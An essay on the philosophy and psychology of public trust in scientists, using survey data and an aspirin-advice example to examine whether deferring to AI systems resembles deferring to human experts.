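# Public trust in scientists as a model for public deference to AI, and where it fails

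## What it means to trust scientists and defer to them

Public trust in scientists is the willingness of non-scientists to accept what scientists tell them about things they cannot check themselves. Nearly everyone trusts scientists in this way. For example, most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the studies and would not know how to judge them. Philosophers ask when such acceptance is reasonable, psychologists study the qualities people look for in an expert, and polling organisations track how much the public trusts scientists.

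People now ask AI systems the kinds of questions they rely on scientists to answer, and on many subjects these systems can give better answers than their users could. Some writers therefore treat trust in scientists as a model for trust in AI. They may mean that the public should defer to a capable AI system as it does to scientists, or that it will. The first claim needs evidence of how good the system is as a source, and the second needs surveys and experiments on whether people trust it. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other, because people have placed great trust in frauds and often disbelieve sound advice.

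### A question about aspirin

A 58-year-old man has never had a heart attack, but his father died of one. He has heard that a small daily dose of aspirin protects the heart, and he wonders whether to start taking it. Aspirin makes blood clot less readily, which lowers the chance of a heart attack but raises the chance of serious bleeding in the stomach or brain. Which effect matters more depends on age, medical history and other personal factors. Working out the balance takes large trials and a lot of statistics, and the man has no medical training.

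A man asks a public-health scientist who works on heart disease whether he should start taking aspirin, and the scientist advises him not to. He then gives a chatbot the same information and gets the same advice, for much the same reasons. Even if the advice is correct, he cannot confirm it himself. He could look up the trials, but he could not tell a well-run trial from a poor one. If he decides not to take aspirin, it will be largely because of who, or what, advised him.

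### Reliance, trust and deference

Everyday speech does not distinguish between several things the man might be doing. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed, with no assumption about motives, as when people rely on bridges and clocks. Trust is reliance that also expects the other party to be honest and well-meaning.

The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose daily routine was so regular that his neighbours could use it as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habit and not on his goodwill towards them. Someone who trusts depends on the other person's goodwill, and so can be betrayed. Baier defines trust, as a first approximation,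 as accepting that another person could harm one through ill will or indifference, while not expecting it. People can keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning scare, for example, shoppers may still buy from the local grocer because they count on the grocer's wish to protect profits, even if they no longer believe the grocer cares about them.

Baier adds that people trust someone *with* something, and usually leave that person some discretion over how to look after it. The man in the aspirin case trusts the scientist with his health and lets the scientist decide which risks are worth mentioning. He has reason to be disappointed if the scientist misremembered a figure, but he would feel betrayed if he later learned that a company selling a rival drug had paid for the advice. It is much less clear what he could feel towards the chatbot, and philosophers disagree about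 whether an AI system can be an object of trust at all.

Deference differs from trust. To defer to a source is to accept its judgement because the source gave it, without settling the matter oneself. A patient can defer to a surgeon they find cold and vain, so long as the surgeon is usually right, and can trust an old friend completely while ignoring the friend's views on surgery.

The classic defence of deference is the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). It considers a layperson, B, who believes something on the word of an expert, A. B has not done the inquiry that would supply the evidence, and is not competent to do it, perhaps never could be. B also cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. The man is in this position with the aspirin trials. Hardwig argues that B's belief can still be rational, because B can have good reasons to believe that A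 has good reasons, namely that A has carried out a long and systematic inquiry into the subject. Otherwise, we would have to call most beliefs in any complex society irrational, and say that people become less rational as their society learns more.

Hardwig then concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a layperson who tries to judge everything independently will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient, for example, should not diagnose himself, even after reading up a little. It is sensible for him to ask other doctors whether his doctor is any good, but he is then relying on their word too.

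Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim, since learning that the expert has evidence does not make the case for the claim any stronger. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this step in the argument and argues that Hardwig's point about how much people depend on experts does not require it. The objection seems right. If people who study a question carefully tend to reach the truth about it, then learning what they concluded should change a layperson's estimate of what is true, much as a thermometer reading changes an estimate of the temperature. The case for deferring depends little on this dispute, but it depends a good deal on whether people who study a question carefully do tend to reach the truth.

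In a later article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig extended the argument to scientists themselves. Members of a large research team cannot repeat one another's work, and specialists in one technique often cannot judge the results of another. They have to trust their colleagues to be competent, conscientious and truthful. On this account, scientific knowledge rests partly on scientists' character, and a finding that a scientist reports to the public already depends on trust among many researchers.

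### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than that person to find the truth in some domain, and the person recognises this. They disagree about what the person should do with his own reasons. The man with the aspirin has a few: his father's death, an article he once read, and a cousin who took aspirin for years and felt fine.

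Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that an authority's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons. She adapts the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which a legitimate order replaces the reasons a citizen would otherwise weigh. The layperson may remember their reasons but should not count them. The argument is that deferring makes them right more often. Suppose that on yes-or-no medical questions a scientist is right 95 times in 100 and the layperson 60 times in 100, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 41, of which the scientist will be right on 38 and the layperson on 3. If the layperson rejected the scientist's answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, their overall score would fall from 95 to about 83. The layperson does best by always deferring, and will be tempted not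 to if they keep weighing their own reasons.

Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy have each argued against replacement. Lackey prefers to treat the expert as an adviser, whose word is a very strong reason to be weighed alongside other reasons. Her main worry is the expert who says something outrageous. If the scientist told the man to take fifty tablets a day, he ought to refuse, and he can refuse only if what he already knows about tablets still counts. Jäger argues that a good authority often explains, and that it would be odd to tell a person who has understood the explanation to set aside the reasons it gave him. Dormandy argues that someone who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them holds it with less justification than he could, and would do better to give every reason its proper weight.

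On the invented figures, the two views differ little for ordinary questions. The scientist is right about 97 per cent of the time when the man agrees with him and about 93 per cent when the man disagrees. A man who adds his own reasons and weighs them correctly will therefore always hold the scientist's view, with slightly more or less confidence. The views diverge when the source is badly wrong. A defender of replacement can answer Lackey that advice to take fifty tablets is a sign that the speaker is no authority, and that replacement doesn't require anyone to silence doubts about the source. But the man needs his own knowledge of the subject to notice that sign, so Lackey's point still holds for gross errors, though that knowledge won't protect him against subtle ones. Both views also assume that he has identified a real authority.

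### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Psychologists who study how people decide whether to trust someone usually name three qualities that people look for. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman set these out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which dealt with managers and employees. Competence, which they called ability, is having the skills needed in a particular domain. Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, above all honesty. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person for reasons other than profit. Mayer and colleagues distinguished these judgements from trust itself, which they defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party. A person may therefore rate a scientist highly on all three qualities and still decline to take the risk.

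Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme adapted the scheme to experts whom people meet online, in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (2015). Their questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, has fourteen pairs of opposite adjectives. Participants read something by an expert, then rate the expert on a seven-point scale between the two words of each pair. Pairs such as competent–incompetent and experienced–inexperienced measure expertise, honest–dishonest and sincere–insincere measure integrity, and considerate–inconsiderate and responsible–irresponsible measure benevolence. Researchers can vary one feature of the expert, such as their employer or whether they admit an error, and see which of the three scores changes.

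Large surveys use full questions instead of adjectives. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna and colleagues, 2025), the biggest academic study of the subject, asked each respondent twelve questions, including how qualified scientists are, how honest they are, and how concerned they are about people's well-being. It also measured a fourth quality, openness, with questions such as how much attention scientists pay to the views of others.

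All these instruments record how scientists seem to people. A confident charlatan could score well on every one of them.

### Goldman's five cues

To tell the charlatan from the scientist, a layperson needs evidence they can observe. Hardwig had left the case of a patient who hears conflicting opinions from two doctors for later, as a practical difficulty. Alvin Goldman made that case the centre of *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use without becoming an expert. Each is a cue, an observable sign that goes with reliability, and each works among scientists for a reason.

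1. The arguments that the experts give. The man cannot judge the premises, but he can notice whether one side answers the other's objections or dodges them. Scientists spend their careers facing informed critics, so those whose views have support in the evidence can usually produce it on demand.
2. The agreement of other experts. Scientists who work from different data and by different methods would seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. Goldman stresses that numbers add little if the others are only repeating what a leader told them.
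3. Credentials, which Goldman treats as one form of appraisal by people who are able to judge experts. A degree or a post tracks competence because people who already had the knowledge examined the candidate and could have said no.
4. Interests and biases. A scientist who stands to gain from one answer has a motive to shade the evidence, perhaps without noticing, so the absence of such a stake removes a common source of error.
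5. Track record. A long run of correct answers to hard questions is unlikely to be luck.

Goldman thought the last of these might be the best evidence available to a layperson, and explained how someone who does not understand the field could use it. People without training cannot follow the calculation that predicts an eclipse, but they can go outside on the day and see whether it happens. The kind of medical advice the man is seeking is harder to check this way. If he follows the scientist's advice and has no heart attack in the next ten years, he has learned almost nothing, because most men like him would have had none either way. He needs someone to have counted outcomes across thousands of patients, and he has to trust that person's count.

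Credentials and track record mostly help people judge a scientist's competence, while the scientist's interests help them judge integrity and benevolence. The reliability of these cues depends on the institutions and incentives behind them. Credentials are informative because universities fail some students, and agreement among scientists is informative because scientists gain by showing that a colleague is wrong. A layperson who goes by the cues is relying on those institutions and incentives, usually without knowing much about them.

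### How much people trust scientists now

Surveys show a decline in trust in science since the COVID-19 pandemic, but not the collapse that people often describe. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries between November 2022 and August 2023. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), average trust was 3.62. Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint. The ranking of countries is somewhat uncertain because statistical checks did not establish that people in different countries used the scale in the same way.

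The separate scores are more informative than the total. Scientists averaged 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness. 78 per cent of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, 57 per cent thought most scientists were honest, and 56 per cent thought most were concerned about people's well-being. Few took the opposite view. On honesty, for example, 11 per cent thought most scientists were dishonest and 31 per cent chose the middle of the scale. Many people are sure that scientists are competent but undecided about their motives. A university education made very little difference to trust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people distrust scientists mainly because they know too little.

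The longest recent series of US polls on trust in scientists' motives comes from the Pew Research Center. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 5,111 adults from 20 to 26 October 2025, in which 77 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The figure was 87 per cent in April 2020 and 73 per cent in October 2023, so confidence has recovered a little from its low. The gap between the parties has widened. In April 2020, 91 per cent of Democrats and 85 per cent of Republicans expressed such confidence, compared with 90 and 65 per cent in October 2025. Almost all of the fall among Republicans came before the end of 2021.

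Trust in scientists is still relatively high. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 28 countries by the Edelman Trust Institute, a think tank, in which 76 per cent of respondents trusted scientists, 54 per cent journalists and 49 per cent government leaders. Pearson also notes that Americans lost confidence in the police, business leaders and elected officials while they were losing confidence in scientists. Part of the American decline in trust in scientists therefore probably reflects falling confidence in institutions generally.

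The newest worldwide figures show a decline in trust. For the latest edition of its Global Monitor, Wellcome (2026), a British foundation that funds health research, drew on 2025 interviews with more than 140,000 people in 140 countries. *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, a news report carried by the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives the trend for the 108 countries covered in all three rounds. The share of people with at least some trust in science rose from 77 per cent in 2018 to 80 per cent in 2020, then fell to 72 per cent in 2025. The share with little or no trust was 13 per cent in both earlier rounds and 19 per cent in the last. The share with "a lot" of trust in scientists, as distinct from science, rose from 34 to 43 per cent during the pandemic and has since dropped to 32 per cent.

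Trust varied more with financial security in these results than it did with university education in the 68-country study. Among people living comfortably, 39 per cent trusted science a lot, against 20 per cent of those struggling financially. Wellcome's data show where trust declined but not why. When the results came out, Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation attributed the decline to people who believe that science could improve their lives but see that it has not. Their complaint is about scientists' benevolence, or at least about whose problems scientists choose to work on, rather than their competence.

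The wording of a question also changes the answer a good deal. Salisbury reports in *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* that 52 per cent of Americans told Wellcome they trusted science a lot, twice the world average. In the same year, only 28 per cent of Americans told Pew they had a great deal of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The two surveys used different samples and answer scales, so the gap is only a rough measure, but like the 68-country scores, it suggests that people have more faith in scientists' knowledge than in their commitment to the public interest. Answers also depend on which scientists people have in mind. In a British survey of 4,262 adults, described in Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63 per cent gave scientists in general a high trust rating, but only 34 per cent gave one to scientists who work in private companies.

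## The argument that AI can be trusted as experts are

The man who asked about aspirin could not follow the scientist's reasoning or the chatbot's. Several philosophers have built a four-step argument on this similarity.

1. Laypeople cannot follow an expert's reasoning or judge the evidence for it.
2. They can nevertheless have good reason to defer to the expert.
3. An AI system stands in the same relation to its user when it is opaque, which means that the user cannot follow its route to an answer.
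4. Users can therefore have good reason to defer to an opaque AI system, on the same terms.

The first two steps come from Hardwig, and few philosophers reject them. Most of the dispute is about whether people stand in the same relation to AI as to experts. Deferring to experts is reasonable because of things such as their long study and the scrutiny of their colleagues. Being unable to follow their reasoning is not itself a reason to believe them, since most people cannot follow an astrologer's charts either. The argument succeeds only if AI systems also have those things, or something that serves the same purpose.

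### Ross's blueprint for opaque AI

Ross makes the argument most fully in *AI and the expert* (2022). She is responding to the many regulators and ethicists who want AI systems to be transparent so that, for instance, a person denied a loan can find out why. Ross thinks they value transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and that there are other ways to show this. Patients trust doctors without understanding their reasoning, because medical boards examine and license doctors and because someone without the skill would not normally hold the job. On this account, trust in experts rests on their expertise and on the institutions that verify it, rather than on faith in their goodness. Ross concedes that the comparison would fail if that trust required distinctively human traits, such as a desire to promote the greater good.

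She then translates Hardwig's conditions for deferring to an expert into conditions for using an opaque AI system.

| A layperson may defer to an expert if | People may use an opaque AI system if |
|---|---|
| the layperson has not done the reasoning | neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the intended scale |
| the layperson is not capable of doing it | transparent models cannot in practice do the task |
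| the layperson cannot assess the evidence or see how it supports the conclusion | nobody can satisfactorily explain the model in the time that the task allows |

Ross's translation makes Hardwig's conditions much harder to meet, because Hardwig describes one person who cannot do the work, while Ross requires that nobody can do it by transparent means. The man with the aspirin easily meets Hardwig's conditions. It is doubtful that his chatbot meets Ross's, because doctors give this kind of advice every day, and published calculators with visible formulas already estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. Ross could answer that there are too few doctors to advise everyone who asks a chatbot, but it would still be hard to show that no transparent tool could do the job. Her argument is stronger for some of the other uses she has in mind, such as predicting extreme weather or protecting the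 world's food supply, where there can be too much data for any human team to analyze.

Ross also asks whether the benefits of doing a task well outweigh both the harm of doing it badly and the harm of not doing it. She expects her conditions to rule out many of the most criticised uses of AI. For example, an opaque model that screens job applicants might use postcode and university together as a substitute for race without anyone noticing. Even where she would allow opaque AI, she wants people to watch for biased results and to make the value judgements.

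None of these conditions shows that a model is any good. To establish that, Ross draws on two things that support trust in human experts. Professional bodies certify doctors and lawyers and can strike them off, and experts who trained separately and use different methods often reach the same conclusion. Her equivalents for AI are some form of certification, and agreement among several models with different designs and training data.

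Ross acknowledges that people trust medical licensing because it has worked for a long time, and that no method of certifying AI has such a history. She suggests that training epochs, or complete passes through a model's training data, might stand in for years, though she calls any such substitute highly speculative. Epochs seem a poor substitute, because people came to trust licensing by seeing how licensed doctors' patients fared, and further passes through the same data provide no such check.

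### Two kinds of opacity

Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the comparison between experts and AI on which the argument depends. Both may be opaque to some degree, but Boisseau denies that this makes them both "black boxes" that non-experts should trust in the same blind way.

The opacity of experts differs in kind from that of AI. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on AI as a source of testimony, calls the expert's opacity justificatory and the AI's explanatory. A layperson cannot see what justifies a heart specialist's advice, but another heart specialist could follow the reasoning and point out a mistake in it. A chatbot's engineers can explain in general how training shaped the model, but even they usually cannot tell which features of a person's message led to its advice, or how much each one counted.

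This difference is serious because trust in experts is less blind than it looks. The man relies on other scientists who can follow the reasoning he cannot, and who would object if it were bad. No one can yet do quite the same for a chatbot. But a radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say how, and her colleagues then have to judge her by how often she is right. They can judge an AI system the same way.

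Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy has a more modest aim than Boisseau supposes. Its defenders want to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which does not require showing that AI is an expert. On that reading, Majszak and Sartori find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful. To refute the analogy, a critic who lists ways in which a chatbot is unlike a heart specialist must also show that one of the missing features is what makes a source authoritative.

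The reply has a drawback, because the less authority requires, the more things have it. Bell raises this objection to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who defines an epistemic authority, roughly, as anything that gives a strong enough indication of the truth. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so by this definition they are an authority on it, which Bell finds unacceptable. The definition would also make the comparison with experts unnecessary, because people would need to know only that a chatbot is usually right, as they know that a thermometer is.

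Majszak and Sartori suggest that AI is a new kind of case, one that could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Philosophers of science disagree about what scientists need in order to rely on such a system. Duede argues that past success alone cannot justify believing that a model built with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, is reliable. With a microscope, scientists also have a theory of optics that explains why it works. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues more optimistically that scientists can depend on an opaque system once they have established its reliability, even if, as Inkeri Koskinen objects, there is nobody they could trust to understand everything it has learned. It bases this view on AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

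AlphaFold2 is a favourable example for this argument because laboratories can measure a protein's shape and compare it with AlphaFold2's prediction. A man who gets advice about aspirin from an AI has no such way to check it.

### When to withhold deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". They give information and advice as experts do, and in some domains they are more accurate than experts and find patterns that no person could. Some philosophers object that an authority must have beliefs and intend to communicate them. Lange replies that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which he takes as a reason to drop this requirement. That inference is too quick, because people can treat a system as an authority without being right to do so. Lange's point about accuracy is a better reason, since outsiders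 can measure accuracy without deciding whether a machine has beliefs.

Lange then asks whether an AI authority's answer should replace the user's own reasons, as Zagzebski holds for human authorities. The idea is even more appealing with AI, which doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a person. But he argues that three familiar objections to replacement also become stronger.

Authorities sometimes overlook things a layperson knows. A scientist might not know that a man once had a stomach ulcer, which would make aspirin more dangerous for him. Lange expects users to assume that a very accurate system has already taken such things into account, and so to dismiss their own reasons more readily than they would with a human expert.

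Another objection concerns people whose community has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Lange thinks AI could trap them more thoroughly because it can also shape what they see, often without their noticing. He adds that AI systems lack signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people recognize when a human authority is going wrong.

Finally, people who set aside their own reasons to defer to an AI may not get any from it. A doctor who accepts a diagnosis from an image-reading system may not know which features of the image most influenced the diagnosis. If she also stops using her own medical reasoning, she cannot explain the diagnosis.

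Lange's point about missing signs applies better to image-reading systems than to current chatbots, which often express doubt and write out their reasoning before they answer. These features may not protect users much. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), displayed reasoning makes AI seem intellectually superior and encourages people to defer to it. So although the reasoning could help a careful reader catch a mistake, it may also make readers less inclined to look for one.

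Lange therefore prefers Lackey's view, on which the authority is an adviser. In practice, the user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four circumstances:

1. The question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
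4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When two excellent and equally reliable sources disagree, a layperson who knows only that they disagree has no reason to prefer either answer. Suppose that each source answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on between nine and ten questions in every 100, and each will be right on half of those.

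A defender of replacement could accept most of Lange's list, since an unsuitable domain, a known bias and a rival authority are reasons to doubt the source itself. Lange departs from replacement when he lets the user's own knowledge of the subject count. Even then, he notes, the user can sometimes give the system the missing information and ask again. For example, the man can mention his ulcer and see whether the advice changes.

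The other conditions are harder for him to meet. He doesn't know which medical questions anyone has tested the chatbot on, and he sees too few of its answers to detect a bias. Lange admits that his account is demanding and concludes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. He says narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results. A person using a general-purpose chatbot alone mostly can't arrange the safeguards that a hospital can.

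### Whether an authority has to understand

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. They argue that expertise requires understanding, and that AI systems lack both understanding and the abilities that go with it. They do allow AI some authority, but only a weak form and only in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine announcing the paper.

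Ferrario and colleagues add that a person who successfully uses an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. They think discussions of trust in AI should be about this hybrid. For the man with the aspirin, this would mean trusting a doctor who uses the system well, rather than the system alone. He could hardly form such a hybrid himself, because he does not know enough medicine to notice the system's mistakes.

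*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the more sweeping objection that language models have no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. On this account, they distinguish continuations of a text by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. Readers therefore get plausible language that has not been checked against evidence as a human judgement has. On this view, it is a mistake even to ask whether a model deserves trust, because a model is not the kind of thing that could.

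These objections may well show that AI isn't an expert in the full sense, but they don't show that people should refuse to defer to it. People rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs. Likely answers and true answers also overlap a good deal when developers train a model by rewarding correct ones. Understanding matters to a layperson mainly because of what it lets an expert do. A doctor who understands why aspirin causes bleeding can advise a patient unlike anyone in the trials. A patient would lose little by an AI system's lack of understanding if it advised unusual patients equally well, but would have reason to be wary if it advised them badly, whatever philosophers decided about its inner states. Researchers can find out how well the system does by testing it on unusual cases.

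### Hesse's account of analogy

These disputes are about which differences between experts and AI are relevant. The philosopher Mary Hesse addressed the general problem in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), which examines how scientists use something familiar to reason about something they are trying to understand. One of her examples is physicists picturing gas molecules as billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse calls such shared features the positive analogy. Billiard balls are also coloured and shiny, unlike molecules, and these known differences are the negative analogy. The features that nobody has yet placed in either group are the neutral analogy, and they make the model useful because each suggests something to investigate.

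Scientists and AI systems both answer questions, both have a record of right and wrong answers, and laypeople cannot follow either of them. Among the differences Bell lists, human speakers have beliefs, can be sincere, and can suffer for their mistakes, while an AI system can be hacked and may carry the biases of the people who built it. Much of what a layperson would most like to know is still in the neutral analogy, the points on which it is not yet known whether the two are alike. One example is whether the cues that help people choose between two scientists also help them choose between two chatbots.

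Bell proposes that philosophers reason about AI as if it were a human giving testimony, and uses Hesse's conditions to decide when a conclusion about the human also holds for the AI. Suppose that an expert has some features P, such as a good track record, and that because of them the expert has a further feature R, such as being worth deferring to. We can infer that an AI system has R too if three conditions hold:

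- The AI system has features that resemble P.
- In the expert, P causes R. Bell broadens this to include cases where P makes R true without causing it, because being worth deferring to is not a physical effect.
- There is no known essential difference between the two. Bell narrows this to differences that would stop P from leading to R in the AI system.

Bell uses these conditions to reconstruct Ross's argument and finds no difference between AI and human experts that defeats it. He reaches the same conclusion about choosing between two AI systems. He argues that consensus, track record and bias are evidence of which source is probably right, whether or not the source has beliefs or personal relationships.

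That verdict leaves out why those signs are informative. Consensus among scientists counts partly because they gain by correcting one another. An AI system has no career to advance, and Bell himself notes that, unlike people, it is invulnerable to the consequences of its judgements. That difference might block the inference from consensus without affecting the one from track record, so each sign needs to be examined separately.

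### A test for differences

Bell's narrowed condition leads to a test. A disanalogy, meaning a difference between scientists and AI, matters if it does either of two things:

- It breaks the reason why a cue tracks reliability.
- It changes how people come to trust a source.

Differences between scientists and AI can make a cue unreliable, which affects whether people who rely on it are right to trust AI. They can also change how trust forms, which affects whether people will trust AI and whether findings about scientists predict that trust. Some differences have only one of these effects. For example, Bell imagines a medical AI system that speaks to patients in a flat, unemotional way. Patients might trust it less, though its manner need not make its advice any less accurate.

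One trivial difference is that scientists are made of living cells and chatbots run on silicon chips. Luck is no more likely to produce a long record of correct answers on a chip than in a brain. The chips also don't affect how people come to trust a chatbot, because users never see them and wouldn't know if the company switched to another kind. People may well react to hearing that a source is a machine, but they are then reacting to their beliefs about machines, such as the belief that machines have no interests of their own. Each of those beliefs needs to be tested separately.

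A much more serious difference concerns Goldman's first cue, how well experts argue. The cue works among scientists because informed critics expose weak evidence, but a chatbot can write persuasively with or without good evidence. The man could ask it for the case for taking aspirin and then the case against, and get two well-organised answers, each with replies to the obvious objections. A skilled barrister could do the same, but people know that barristers argue for whoever hires them. The quality of a chatbot's argument is therefore weaker evidence that its conclusion is true than the quality of a scientist's.

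The same difference probably changes how people come to trust. If displayed reasoning makes AI seem superior, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* claims, people are still responding to a cue that has lost much of its value. They also seldom check what AI tells them. Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear with search results, and the same paper cites a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of searchers click a link to check the summary against its source. This doesn't show that the rest believed what they read.

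The chatbot's advice about aspirin may be right and well explained, but the man can't tell that from the explanation. He has to rely on other cues, such as the chatbot's track record or what other sources advise.

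## Accountability for a wrong answer

If the advice about aspirin turns out to be wrong, the man may want someone to answer for it. Scientists are accountable for their claims, which means that others can require them to justify a claim and can punish them for making it dishonestly or with gross carelessness. Nobody can dismiss a chatbot from its post or bar it from its profession. Accountability differs from reputation because it depends on bodies that have rules and can impose penalties, while people can think less of a scientist without any formal process.

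Accountability could make a scientist's unchecked claims more reliable, because the threat of punishment gives scientists a reason to be careful and honest, and investigations remove some of those who are not. How much reliability is lost when the source is an AI depends on how well accountability works among scientists and on whether someone else is held accountable for the AI.

### What scientists answer for

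US federal rules define research misconduct as inventing data, falsifying it or plagiarising, whether intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error doesn't count. When someone makes an allegation, the scientist's university decides whether it merits an investigation. If it does, a committee examines the data and interviews those involved. If the committee finds misconduct, the university can dismiss the scientist, journals can retract the papers, and the government can cut off research funding. Prison is very rare, but in 2006 a judge sentenced Eric Poehlman, who studied obesity and ageing at the University of Vermont, to a year and a day for using invented data to win grants.

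Most scientists who cheat probably escape punishment. Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys of researchers in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009) and found that about 2 per cent admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. In a later Dutch survey, about 8 per cent admitted fabrication or falsification within the previous three years. The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research funded by the country's health agencies, makes only about ten findings of misconduct a year, and the largest of those agencies supports more than 300,000 researchers. At that rate, about one researcher in 1,000 would face a finding during a 30-year career, far fewer than the one in 50 who admit to misconduct. The comparison is crude, since universities handle some cases themselves and the surveys cover many countries.

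Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, though most came from one publisher that was removing fraudulent articles. Journals still retract only about one paper in 500, and many researchers whose papers are retracted face no further penalty.

Scientists also face no sanction for being honestly wrong. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises doctors, recommended daily aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, after large new trials, the panel called the benefit small for people aged 40 to 59 and advised those over 60 not to start. Nobody punished the panel for its earlier advice, and there was no reason to. An Italian court did convict six scientists of manslaughter in 2012 for reassuring residents of L'Aquila before an earthquake killed more than 300 people, but an appeal court cleared them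 two years later.

The man therefore can't count on anyone punishing the scientist if the advice is wrong. He can more reasonably expect that other scientists can ask for the evidence behind it, and that the scientist would be in trouble if there were none.

### Koskinen's argument about AI in science

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI disrupts this arrangement even among scientists. Her argument has four steps:

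1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, so science needs trust between people who can take responsibility for what they do.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility. Scientists can rely on it but cannot trust it.
3. If an AI system is opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility on its behalf.
4. The accepted account of trust in science therefore does not cover science that uses opaque AI.

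The first step extends Hardwig's point about research teams. Koskinen adds that scientists make value judgements throughout their work, and that colleagues have to trust these judgements too. For example, a researcher who sorts thousands of scans must decide what to do with doubtful ones, which means judging whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to report one that isn't there.

A possible objection to the argument is that scientists have long used instruments they don't understand. Koskinen replies that somebody else did understand them, and that scientists trust an instrument's designers just as people crossing a bridge trust its engineers and builders. She thinks many AI systems are different because they are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essentially opaque, meaning that humans, by their nature, cannot know everything relevant to how the system reaches its results. On this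 view, more training for scientists would not help, and the developers can't fully understand the systems either.

One of Koskinen's examples is a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is in a picture, a classifier labels the picture a toaster, whatever else it contains. Researchers could guard against this flaw once they knew of it, although they were not entirely sure why the patch worked. A scientist will notice when the software labels a seagull a toaster, but Koskinen is more worried about equally serious mistakes that are harder to see. She does not object to scientists using AI to suggest ideas that they then test by other means.

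Her argument is about trust among scientists, so it needs a further premise to apply to the public. When laypeople hear about an AI-assisted finding from scientists, the premise could be that laypeople's reasons for believing it depend on scientists being able to answer to one another, which Hardwig's account supports. The man who consults a chatbot has no scientist in between, so the argument would need a stronger premise, that laypeople should defer only to a source for which someone can take full responsibility. That premise is much harder to defend, because a layperson mainly needs the source to be right, and accountability matters to him because it helps make that likely.

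### Replies from Peters and Ortmann

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, rejects the third step. He says that taking responsibility for a system might require either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument needs the first requirement, which Peters thinks is far too demanding. Parents commonly have to pay for damage done by a three-year-old, though they cannot follow what goes on in the child's brain. Scientists don't have full insight into their own thinking either, so by that standard they could not take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

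Peters also warns that Koskinen's view could let AI companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody understands their products. Koskinen replies that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for such tools, but cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility" for them. That would require someone who can explain, on request, the basis on which the tool classified a particular case.

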